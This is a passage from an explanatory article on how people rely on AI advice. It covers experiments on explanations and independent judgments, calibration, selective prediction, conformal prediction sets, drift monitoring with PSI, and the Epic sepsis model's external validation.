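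Explanations did much better in a third experiment, which used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time, and each of the four groups had 20 people. Accuracy was 72.5% with a language model's explanation, 55.5% with an expert's explanation, 48.5% with the answer alone and 47.0% with probabilities. Participants who saw the language model's explanations accepted more of the right answers than those who saw the answer alone (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% compared with 27.5%). Few experiments have produced this combination, which is what appropriate reliance should look like.

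The type of task may account for the contrast. An LSAT question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can check a written argument and notice a step that doesn't follow. To check a written account of a visual puzzle, a reader has to turn it back into shapes, which is nearly as much work as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues also conclude that the form of help should suit the task. However, they used different language models in the two kinds of experiment, so the explanations may also have differed in quality.

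Many practical predictions are hard to check. A reader can't tell from a student's record alone whether weekly study time outweighs absences, so a fluent argument that the student will pass is hard to fault. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people recruited through the online platform Prolific to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Some saw only a prediction from GPT-4o, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the styles or from the prediction alone (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03), and a large part of the overall increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive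 explanations slowed people down without convincing them further.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues had a more favourable headline result. Mishra and colleagues varied whether participants saw the separate photo and specification assessments and whether they saw written explanations from GPT-5.1. The 240 participants were Prolific users in Germany or Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but weren't dealers. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points (from 61.8% to 63.9%) when participants saw one overall assessment, and by 3.8 points (from 63.1% to 66.9%) when they also saw the two separate ones.

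In the pooled data, the gain was significant on the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025). On a two-sided test, which also allows for harm, the 95% interval for the odds of a correct decision just reaches the value for no effect. In this experiment, "appropriate reliance" also means only the share of correct decisions.

The gain came mostly from people agreeing with the system more often. With explanations, participants followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without them, and overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%. Only the first change was significant. For a system that is right 75% of the time, the formula above gives 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points, which matches the measured overall gain. There was no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Every group would have done better by accepting all of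 the system's advice, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

### Estimating the most an explanation could add

A null result is hard to interpret on its own. The explanation may have been bad, people may have ignored it, or there may have been nothing left for it to improve. Guo and colleagues proved that an explanation can't help an ideal decision-maker with full information. They also developed a way to estimate, before an experiment is run, how much an explanation could improve decisions.

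Their method compares the scores of ideal agents that see different amounts of information. For example, suppose a doctor must decide whether to order biopsies in a population where 40% of patients have the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if the patient is healthy, and no biopsy scores 0.5. An ideal agent that knows only the 40% rate never orders a biopsy and scores 0.5. If the full records divide the patients into two equal groups, with disease rates of 70% and 10%, an ideal agent with the records orders biopsies only for the first group and averages (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6.

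The difference, 0.1, is the most that anyone could gain from using the records perfectly instead of ignoring them. In symbols,

$$\Delta=R_X-R_\varnothing$$

where $R_X$ is the ideal score with all the information about each case and $R_\varnothing$ is the ideal score with none. A second quantity takes account of what people already know. It replaces $R_\varnothing$ with the score of an ideal agent that sees only people's unaided decisions. If that agent scores 0.58, doctors have already used most of the information in the records, and only 0.02 remains. With real hospital records and the same scoring, Guo and colleagues estimated the first quantity at about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score without any records.

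They then applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Highlighting important words raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive. They already did this well, and the explanations contained almost no useful information that their decisions didn't already reflect. The measured effects ranged from −2 points to +1. The researchers could have predicted this result from a pilot study without any explanations.

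The method predicts where an explanation could help, but not whether its content will cause any gain. In the hotel experiment, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, and the interval for that gain (3 to 10) overlaps with the interval for the real highlights (7 to 13). People who are bad at a task may improve when anything makes them read more carefully.

The ceiling is also an estimate. For text or images, the researchers have to sort cases into a limited number of groups, because otherwise the ideal agent would memorise every case and look perfect. Sorting discards detail, so the true ceiling may be higher. People who start out performing worse than the agent with no information can also gain more than $\Delta$, just by learning how common each outcome is.

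### Collecting the two judgments separately

If people can't tell good advice from bad, an organisation could use a procedure that doesn't require them to. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

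This amounts to a majority vote of three, with the third vote needed only to break a tie. If people are right with probability $h$, the AI with probability $m$, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

$$hm+h^2(1-m)+(1-h)mh$$

The terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right at first, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. If people are 70% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, the resulting accuracy is 82.6%, better than either alone. If people are only 51% accurate, it falls to 66%, well below the AI alone.

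Berger and colleagues estimated the procedure's accuracy on ten existing datasets by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies and detecting deepfakes. The procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. Four of the datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 variants. The procedure was more accurate than 11 of these variants, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three.

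All three losses came from the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Participants were right only 51.1% of the time without help, which made them poor tiebreakers. The result with dermatologists is more relevant to operators. Explanations added nothing to the AI's advice for dermatologists, while separate judgments improved accuracy by 3 points.

The advantage comes from cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first judgment. When the AI was right, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker reached that answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers sided with it only 47% of the time. The AI was right more often than wrong in these disagreements (21% of all cases against 13%), so separate judgments gained about eight correct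 decisions per hundred cases and lost about four. With a model as biased as the one in the JAMA trial, the losses could easily exceed the gains.

The comparison is also slightly unfair because it sets two people and an AI against one person and an AI. Some of the benefit may come simply from a second opinion, and a fairer test would let the advised person consult a colleague too. Nobody in these datasets worked under the procedure, and people might take less care over a first judgment if they know that someone else will settle any disagreement.

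The second person was needed in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for hotel reviews. A dermatology department could reserve its most experienced doctor for that role, an arrangement that improved accuracy considerably in the simulations. A plant with only one maintenance planner has no second person to break the tie.

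## Confidence scores and prediction sets

A planner working alone can still choose which of a model's outputs to check if they have some sign of how likely each one is to be wrong. A model can give a confidence score, which is a percentage attached to an answer. It can also give a prediction set, which is a list of labels or a range of values built to contain the true answer with a chosen probability.

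### Checking and correcting a confidence score

Most classifiers already produce confidence scores. The last layer of a neural network computes a number for each label, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into positive shares that add up to 100%. The shares look like probabilities, but Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the conversion doesn't ensure that they match how often the model is right.

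To check whether they agree, a model builder needs past cases with known answers. Suppose a second model at the pump plant names the part that is failing, and technicians have since opened 1,000 of the pumps it diagnosed. The builder sorts the diagnoses into bins by confidence and counts how many in each bin were right:

| Confidence | Diagnoses | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% or more | 500 | 99% | 98% |
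| 93% to 98% | 300 | 96% | 90% |
| Below 93% | 200 | 90% | 70% |

A reliability diagram plots the last two columns against each other. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. These lie below it, so the model is overconfident. (The same check works for confidence that a language-model agent states in words.)

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

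$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of correct answers in the bin and $\text{conf}_b$ is its average confidence. For the pump diagnoses, the error is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.3 percentage points.

That average doesn't show which scores are unreliable. If the planner wants a second opinion on any diagnosis with less than an 80% chance of being correct, the raw scores will rarely prompt one, even though 200 of the diagnoses are right only 70% of the time. Hullman and colleagues note that ECE gives an upper bound on how much people can lose by treating the scores as accurate, but the bound is loose. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out.

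The simplest correction replaces each raw score with the share of correct answers in its bin, so 90% becomes 70%. Another common method, temperature scaling, divides the last layer's outputs by a constant before the softmax step. A constant above 1 makes every score less extreme. Either way, the builder should fit the correction on cases held out from training. Models usually do better on their training data, so a correction fitted there would leave them overconfident on new pumps. The builder needs another set of held-out cases to check the correction.

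Even a calibrated score may be the wrong number for the person reading it. A calibrated 70% means that about 70% of all diagnoses with that score are correct. A planner who can hear the bearing grinding has evidence that the model lacks, and should be more than 70% confident that the bearing is at fault. Hullman and colleagues consider this common in medicine and law, where organisations often keep experts involved because they may have extra information.

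Evidence is mixed on whether people benefit from calibrated scores. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI's help, and found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of the participants' decisions by 20%. In the puzzle and law-school experiments by Cohen and colleagues, however, people who saw probabilities did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer.

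### Sending uncertain cases to a person

An organisation can also use confidence scores without showing them to anyone. In selective prediction, the subject of *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a model answers only when its confidence is high enough, and the remaining cases can go to a person. The merchant's system for screening orders for fraud works much like this.

The choice of threshold trades errors against staff time. Suppose the plant has corrected its scores to 98%, 90% and 70%, and that an engineer takes five minutes to review a diagnosis and is right 85% of the time:

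| Refer diagnoses below | Cases referred | Engineer's hours | Model's errors | Engineer's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referrals | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 200 | 17 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 95% | 500 | 42 | 10 | 75 | 85 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% costs 25 more hours and makes the results worse. The extra 300 cases are ones where the model is right 90% of the time and the engineer only 85%. If $h$ is the engineer's accuracy, $p$ the model's confidence, $c$ the cost of an error and $r$ the cost of a review, a referral is worthwhile when

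$$(h-p)\,c>r$$

With errors at 400 dollars and reviews at 20, the engineer should review anything below 80%.

This assumes that the engineer is equally accurate on every case, which may be optimistic. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that people tended to struggle with the same examples as the model. If the engineer is right on only 65% of the 200 hardest diagnoses, referring them produces 70 errors instead of the model's 60. The plant therefore has to measure its engineer's accuracy on the cases it would refer.

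Selective prediction also requires scores that rank right answers above wrong ones, which calibration doesn't ensure. A model that gives every diagnosis a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but the plant can only pick cases for review at random. Referring 200 of them would avoid about 20 of the model's errors, compared with 60 in the example above.

Rabanser explains why calibration alone can't fix this kind of ranking error. Replacing a bin's raw 90% confidence with 70% corrects the bin as a whole, but the engineer still can't tell its 140 right answers from its 60 wrong ones. Rabanser gets a better ranking by comparing copies of the model saved at intermediate points in training. Cases where the copies disagree are more likely to be errors, and the builder can use this signal without changing the model's design or training objective.

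Referral rules can also be abused. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide its errors or deny people service, while keeping its accuracy high. For example, a lender could artificially lower its model's confidence for applicants from one district and then decline to process their applications. A validator might catch this with a reliability diagram for that district, because the model would be right far more often than its confidence implied. Rabanser's defence combines this kind of calibration audit with a cryptographic check.

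### Building an interval from past errors

A planner who needs to know how long pump 7 will last wants a range of hours. Conformal prediction builds one around the output of any existing model. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, and interest among statisticians and machine-learning researchers has exploded in the last ten years or so. The common version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

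1. Set aside 19 pumps that the model did not train on and whose remaining lifetimes are now known. These form the calibration set.
2. Run the model on each one and record how many hours its forecast was off, in either direction.
3. Sort the 19 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Add one for the new pump and multiply by the target of 90%, which gives 20 × 0.9 = 18. Take the 18th smallest error, say 40 hours.
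5. Add and subtract 40 hours from the new forecast. If the model predicts 200 hours for pump 7, the interval is 160 to 240.

For $n$ calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the position of the error to use is

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The reasoning depends only on ranks. If pump 7 comes from the same mix of pumps as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The interval misses only if that error is one of the two largest, and the probability of that is 2 in 20. The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information. The model doesn't have to be good, because a bad model has larger errors and therefore gets wider intervals. With fewer than nine calibration pumps, however, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the only interval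 that meets the 90% target is an infinite one.

For labels, the "error" can be 100% minus the confidence the model gave to the correct label. Suppose the calibration step puts the cut-off for this error at 85%. The set then includes every part with a confidence of at least 15%. If the model gives pump 7's bearing 55%, its seal 25%, its impeller 12% and its motor 8%, the set contains the bearing and the seal. A clear-cut case would produce a set with one part, so the size of the set is a sign of uncertainty.

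Conformal prediction can fix coverage even when the confidence scores are very poor. In one configuration in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of models that screen for eye disease, the raw prediction sets contained the right answer at most 0.2% of the time. Conformal prediction brought coverage close to its target but did not correct the underlying probabilities, so a clinician who read those instead of the sets would not benefit.

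### What 90% coverage leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over all cases. Suppose that 90% of the plant's pumps do routine work, and their intervals contain the true lifetime 95% of the time. The other 10% handle an unusual liquid, and their intervals are right only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is still 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, but the interval for any one of the unusual pumps is more likely to be wrong than right.

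Hullman and colleagues found that applied papers sometimes describe these sets as "personalised" measures of uncertainty. They aren't, because no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual case without further assumptions about the data. The misunderstanding persists in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung-cancer study that presents conformal prediction as a way to convey how much confidence an individual patient's prediction deserves.

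If the groups are known in advance, a builder can improve on this by calibrating each one separately, which would give the unusual pumps wider intervals. Each group then needs enough calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) examines what happens when many groups are tiny, using photographs of 1,081 plant species. Standard conformal prediction gives short lists of candidate species but can leave out the rare ones, and most of the threatened species are rare. Calibrating each species separately makes the lists include rare ones more reliably, but at a 90% target, any species with fewer than nine calibration photographs has to appear in every list, so the lists become extremely long.

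Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. One divides the model's confidence in a species by how common the species is, which moves rare plants up the list. The other uses a cut-off partway between the overall one and the species' own. The second method lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 80%, although coverage stayed close to 90% in their tests.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the plant might have drawn. With only 19 pumps in the set, the chance that the intervals will cover fewer than 80% of future pumps is about one in twelve. With 1,000, coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the standard guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, inexperienced clinicians may rely on sets that are too small.

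### When conditions change

Drift breaks the guarantee because the new cases no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If the plant starts pumping a thicker liquid and the model's errors double, pump 7's error is no longer equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It will tend to be among the largest, and an interval of 40 hours either way will miss far more than 10% of the time.

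Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of repair. One gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble current conditions, which requires some knowledge of how conditions have changed. The other adjusts the intervals as outcomes arrive. For instance, the plant could widen them by 9 hours after every miss and narrow them by 1 hour after every success. The width stabilizes only when successes outnumber misses nine to one, which is 90% coverage.

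This second repair restores only the long-run average. A sudden change still causes a run of misses before the intervals adjust, and the unusual pumps may remain badly covered throughout. The repair also requires observed outcomes, and if the planner replaces every suspect pump before it fails, no one learns how long those pumps would have lasted.

### What a person can do with a prediction set

Even when a prediction set contains the right answer, someone still has to choose from it. Hullman and colleagues' main criticism is that the set doesn't show which members are more likely. Pump 7's set contains bearing and seal, with the bearing at 55%. Another pump might have the same set with the bearing at 80%. Suppose a bearing repair costs 1,000 dollars if the bearing is at fault and 10,000 if anything else is, while a full overhaul always costs 4,000. The expected cost of a bearing repair is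 5,050 dollars for pump 7 and 2,800 for the other pump. The planner should overhaul pump 7 and repair the other pump's bearing, but can't tell this from the sets because they are identical.

A planner who wants to limit the worst outcome can compare the worst result of each action across the members of the set and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Here that means overhauling both pumps. Hullman and colleagues report a proof that this rule is optimal for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants the best worst case. The rule may suit a doctor choosing a risky treatment, but a plant that overhauled every pump with an ambiguous set would waste a lot of money.

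Theorists are extending the rule. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the best rule and the best sets together. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) uses a separate set for each action, for cases where the outcome depends on the action taken. For example, a pump's condition on Saturday depends on whether the planner stops it on Monday.

In practice, people use prediction sets less formally. Some form their own judgment first and then check whether it is in the set, while others consider only the options in the set. Clinicians have described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. The lung-cancer study suggests treating an ambiguous set as a sign that the measurements don't settle the question and the patient needs closer monitoring or more tests. This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the exact coverage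 figure.

### Experiments with prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial to test whether prediction sets make people more accurate. They randomly assigned 450 online participants to one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, one group had no help, another saw the model's top three labels, and a third saw conformal sets. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels.

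People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three labels on all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and below 0.001). On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4%. Most of the benefit came from sets with a single label. Accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9% when a less efficient procedure made the sets slightly larger. Sets had no consistent effect on speed.

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the lists of three, because participants didn't see the model's order of preference or its confidence in each label. The trial also had no group that saw one answer with a calibrated percentage, the obvious alternative for an operator. The emotion sets contained the right label 92% of the time, so people often picked a wrong label when the right one was in the set. The model's first choice alone was more accurate than people with sets on both the emotion task,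 where it was right 67.2% of the time, and the Wikipedia task.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included confidence scores in the alternatives. They had 600 people each label 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. Participants saw no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten or a conformal set, and the top answers came with confidence scores. Twelve of the 16 photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made them unlike the model's training data. "Hard" images are those on which the model did badly:

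| Images | Average labels in set | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Prediction sets helped most on hard images, where the model's top answers were usually wrong, and reduced accuracy on easy ones. Hullman and colleagues later put the advantage of sets on altered images at only 4 percentage points. That is close to the average of a gain of about 15 points over the top-ten display on hard images and a loss of about 6 points on easy ones. A company whose images are mostly easy might therefore lose accuracy by adopting sets.

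People who saw no predictions got 52.2% of the images in the last row right. Those shown a set of 91 labels did about as well, and those shown the other displays did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be better in such cases. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, which reports an earlier experiment with only 15 people per group, proposed a similar approach of showing sets for some cases and leaving others to the expert.

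The drift in this experiment was also a fairly easy case for conformal prediction. The sets grew so much on the altered images that they still contained the right label at least 90% of the time, even though the guarantee no longer applied. Other kinds of drift could produce small sets that omit the right label.

Cresswell and colleagues' results were more uniformly positive, probably because their participants chose among 10 or 20 labels instead of 1,000, which kept the sets short enough to read quickly, and because their top-three lists had no confidence scores. A maintenance planner with four possible faults is closer to the position of these participants, provided that the alternative is also a list without confidence scores.

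*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that prediction sets usually improved people's accuracy but widened the gap between groups on two of three tasks. Equalising coverage across the groups made the gaps larger on all three tasks, probably because raising coverage for a group whose cases are harder to predict requires larger sets, which are less helpful. Calibrating groups separately for fairness can therefore make decisions less equal.

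An organisation could go further and forbid people to choose anything outside the set. Hullman and colleagues cite an image-labelling experiment in which this restriction improved accuracy. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) applied the idea to a series of decisions and got encouraging results, but only in a toy game about containing wildfires. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), people who could select only one AI-chosen option were faster and more accurate than people with two, four or six, but they felt less autonomous. Speed and accuracy did not differ significantly between two, four and six options, so the gain came from removing the choice altogether.

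*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the true class, but often included classes the experts considered unlikely. A pathologist who keeps seeing implausible options may stop reading the sets, and operators can't detect this risk from a coverage figure.

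### Use outside research

The merchant in the fraud example uses score thresholds in live operation, but most of the conformal prediction examples here are closer to research than to deployment. Cresswell and colleagues cite applications in drug discovery, medical diagnosis and forecasting, though their diagnostic example is a prototype that detects lung cancer from a patient's breath. The software in the other lung-cancer study is also a prototype. Pl@ntNet, a live app, gives users a list of candidate species for each photograph, a format that suits prediction sets well. Ding and colleagues tested their methods on its images, but that doesn't show that the app uses those methods.

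The method is attractive to a busy team because it works with any model, requires no retraining and takes a few lines of code. Even so, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a persistent gap between progress on the methods and their practical impact. Its explanation is that predictions are almost never the end goal, and operators instead want to control how errors affect a particular decision. The pump example fits this explanation because the planner wants to limit the cost of breakdowns and only indirectly cares whether 90% of the intervals are right. But this explanation comes from researchers, and a survey of teams that had tried the method and dropped it would be better evidence.

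A shortage of data is another likely obstacle. The builder can't train the model on pumps in the calibration set, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the small benefits they measured may not always justify this. A plant with 40 recorded failures would lose nearly half of its failure examples for training if it set aside 19 for calibration.

Validators also have trouble choosing between methods. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for the US nuclear regulator, report that different techniques gave different uncertainty bands for the same kinds of reactor data and needed different network designs to work well. At the time, an American engineering society was still developing standards for judging the credibility of such models, and an international benchmark planned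 to test their uncertainty estimates in its second phase. Until such standards exist, a validator can at least ask for coverage on recent cases, reported separately for the operating conditions that matter most.

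## Monitoring a deployed model for change and failure

A validator can't measure a model's accuracy on recent cases until their outcomes are known. A lender, for example, may not know for months whether a borrower will default. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who keep models running in production. One engineer in finance told them, "I have no idea how well [models] actually perform on live data." That engineer's outcomes arrived at least two weeks late, and some never arrived. Engineers who had worked on recommendation systems didn't have this problem, because users click on a suggestion or dismiss it almost at once.

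The model's own decision can also hide the outcome. The merchant in the fraud experiments automatically rejects orders with high scores, so it rarely learns how many of them were genuine. If the model started rejecting good customers, sales would fall but the merchant's records wouldn't show any errors. The merchant could get a fair estimate of how many rejected orders are genuine by approving a small random sample of them, but it would have to pay for every fraud in the sample. A hospital couldn't check its alarms this way, because it would have to withhold treatment from a random sample of patients.

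### Measuring a change in the inputs

Until outcomes arrive, operators mostly watch the inputs. Data drift is a change in the inputs, and concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. If the pump plant buys more pumps for slurry, the model's inputs change. If a supplier switches to a tougher bearing, the same vibration may mean less wear, even though the readings look the same.

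The usual measure of data drift is the population stability index (PSI). The model builder sorts an input's values into $r$ bins and compares each bin's share of the training data, $p_j$, with its share of recent data, $q_j$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{r}(q_j-p_j)\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

Suppose half of the training records came from water pumps and half from slurry pumps, while recent records are 70% water and 30% slurry.

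- Water: (0.70 − 0.50) × ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.067
- Slurry: (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30/0.50) = 0.102

The total is about 0.17. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means action is needed. Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of bins and records.

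Ba builds on a test that takes both into account. With $n$ training records and $m$ recent ones, the builder multiplies the PSI by $nm/(n+m)$. If nothing has changed, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with $r-1$ degrees of freedom, where $r$ is the number of bins. With two bins, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. If the plant has 10,000 training records, a PSI of 0.17 gives 3.4 with 20 recent records, which could easily be chance, and 16.8 with 100, which almost certainly isn't.

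Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated drift monitoring that ignores sample size. Each day's data came from the same census dataset as the reference data, so there was no drift. With ten bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) set off alarms on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records and on fewer than 2 with 200. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18, so at least one of 14 inputs will nearly always exceed 0.2.

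This sampling noise doesn't fully explain the alarms at 100 records, where chance alone produces an average index of only 0.09. Rare categories may have contributed. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a shift in one rare bin can dominate the index. Suppose a bin holds 3% of the training data and none of today's, and the software replaces the zero with 0.01% to avoid an undefined logarithm. That bin alone adds 0.17 to the index, as much as the whole shift from slurry to water.

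The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples without sorting them into bins, gave less than one false alarm per 30 days at every sample size in Singh's simulation. It also detected a large artificial shift in people's ages fairly well. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, had few false alarms but almost never detected the shift. Singh recommends a stricter threshold, the Bonferroni correction, to reduce false alarms, but the paper's tables show identical counts with and without it.

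With very large samples, by contrast, the test flags shifts too small to matter. With a million records in each sample, a move from 50/50 to 50.5/49.5 gives a PSI of only 0.0001 but a test statistic of 50, far above the 3.84 threshold. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a system that avoids this by testing whether the drift exceeds a tolerance. The operator still has to choose the tolerance, preferably based on how much drift the model can undergo without performing unacceptably.

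### Why drift and accuracy can move separately

Suppose the pump model is right 90% of the time for water pumps and 70% of the time for slurry pumps:

| What changes | PSI for pump type | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (50% water, 50% slurry) | 0 | 80% |
| More water pumps (70% water) | 0.17 | 84% |
| More slurry pumps (70% slurry) | 0.17 | 76% |
| New bearings in the water pumps cut accuracy there to 60% | 0 | 65% |

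The same PSI accompanies an improvement in one row and a decline in another, and the worst result comes with no input drift. An engineer who retrained the model whenever the PSI passed 0.10 would retrain it in the second and third rows but not in the last.

One way to improve drift monitoring is to give more weight to inputs that matter more to the model. An organisation that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted to do something like this. The simplest version multiplies each input's PSI by its share of the model's total feature importance. If humidity has a PSI of 0.40 and 1% of the importance, its weighted score is 0.004. Vibration, with a PSI of 0.10 and 45% of the importance, scores 0.045, so the engineer checks vibration first even though its drift looks minor.

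This is a sensible way to order a queue, but there seems to be little evidence on how well it picks out harmful drift. The importance figures come from old data, and an input that hardly mattered in training can matter a lot if a broken sensor sends values that were not in the training data. Correlated inputs may also split importance arbitrarily, as with SHAP. The method misses concept drift because neither the inputs nor the model's use of them has changed.

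### What engineers do with the alerts

The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed worried more about sudden faults, such as an empty column or a moved table header, than about slow drift. Simple checks, such as whether a value falls within its allowed range, caught the obvious faults. To catch subtler ones, teams measured the distance between past and live values for each input, but this produced too many alerts. If a team tracks 100 columns and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 63%.

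The engineers discussed false alarms more than any other problem. "You typically ignore most alerts," one said, estimating that 90% needed no immediate action. Teams grew tired of the alerts and silenced some, at the risk of missing a real drop in performance. One company had built a tool that tracked which alerts its staff acted on, so it could cut the unneeded ones. Nobody reported finding the right alert settings. An engineer who had used a commercial monitoring service said that its metrics could help explain a problem afterwards but probably couldn't prevent one.

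Many teams retrained on a schedule instead, some of them daily, and found that this handled slow drift. They chose the schedule mostly for convenience. One team retrained every three to four hours because that was how long training took. But retraining needs recent outcomes, so it doesn't help a team whose outcomes are late or hidden. Some organisations paid people to label live data, and one engineer's team had spent two to three years building a process for this.

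These interviews date from 2021 and 2022. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, cites earlier research that found most production models had no monitoring and that teams with monitoring tended to watch the model's inputs. Even a crude check on accuracy would therefore be an improvement for many organisations.

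### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm can detect most failures and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose 2% of the plant's pumps will fail this week, and the alarm goes off for 80% of those and for 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 pumps, it detects 16 of the 20 that will fail and also goes off for 98 of the 980 that won't. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of cases are failures, the alarm detects a share $d$ of them and it goes off for a share $f$ of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

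$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 14% to 17%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% instead would raise it to 25%, and the rate would have to fall to about 1.6% for half of the alarms to be real. Whether 14% is acceptable depends on how disruptive a check is. A planner who can inspect a pump in ten minutes may be happy to inspect seven to find one that is about to fail, but not if each inspection stops production.

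### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, released a model that alerts hospitals to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and generated alerts for 18% of all patients. About one in eight of those alerts was for a patient who had sepsis.

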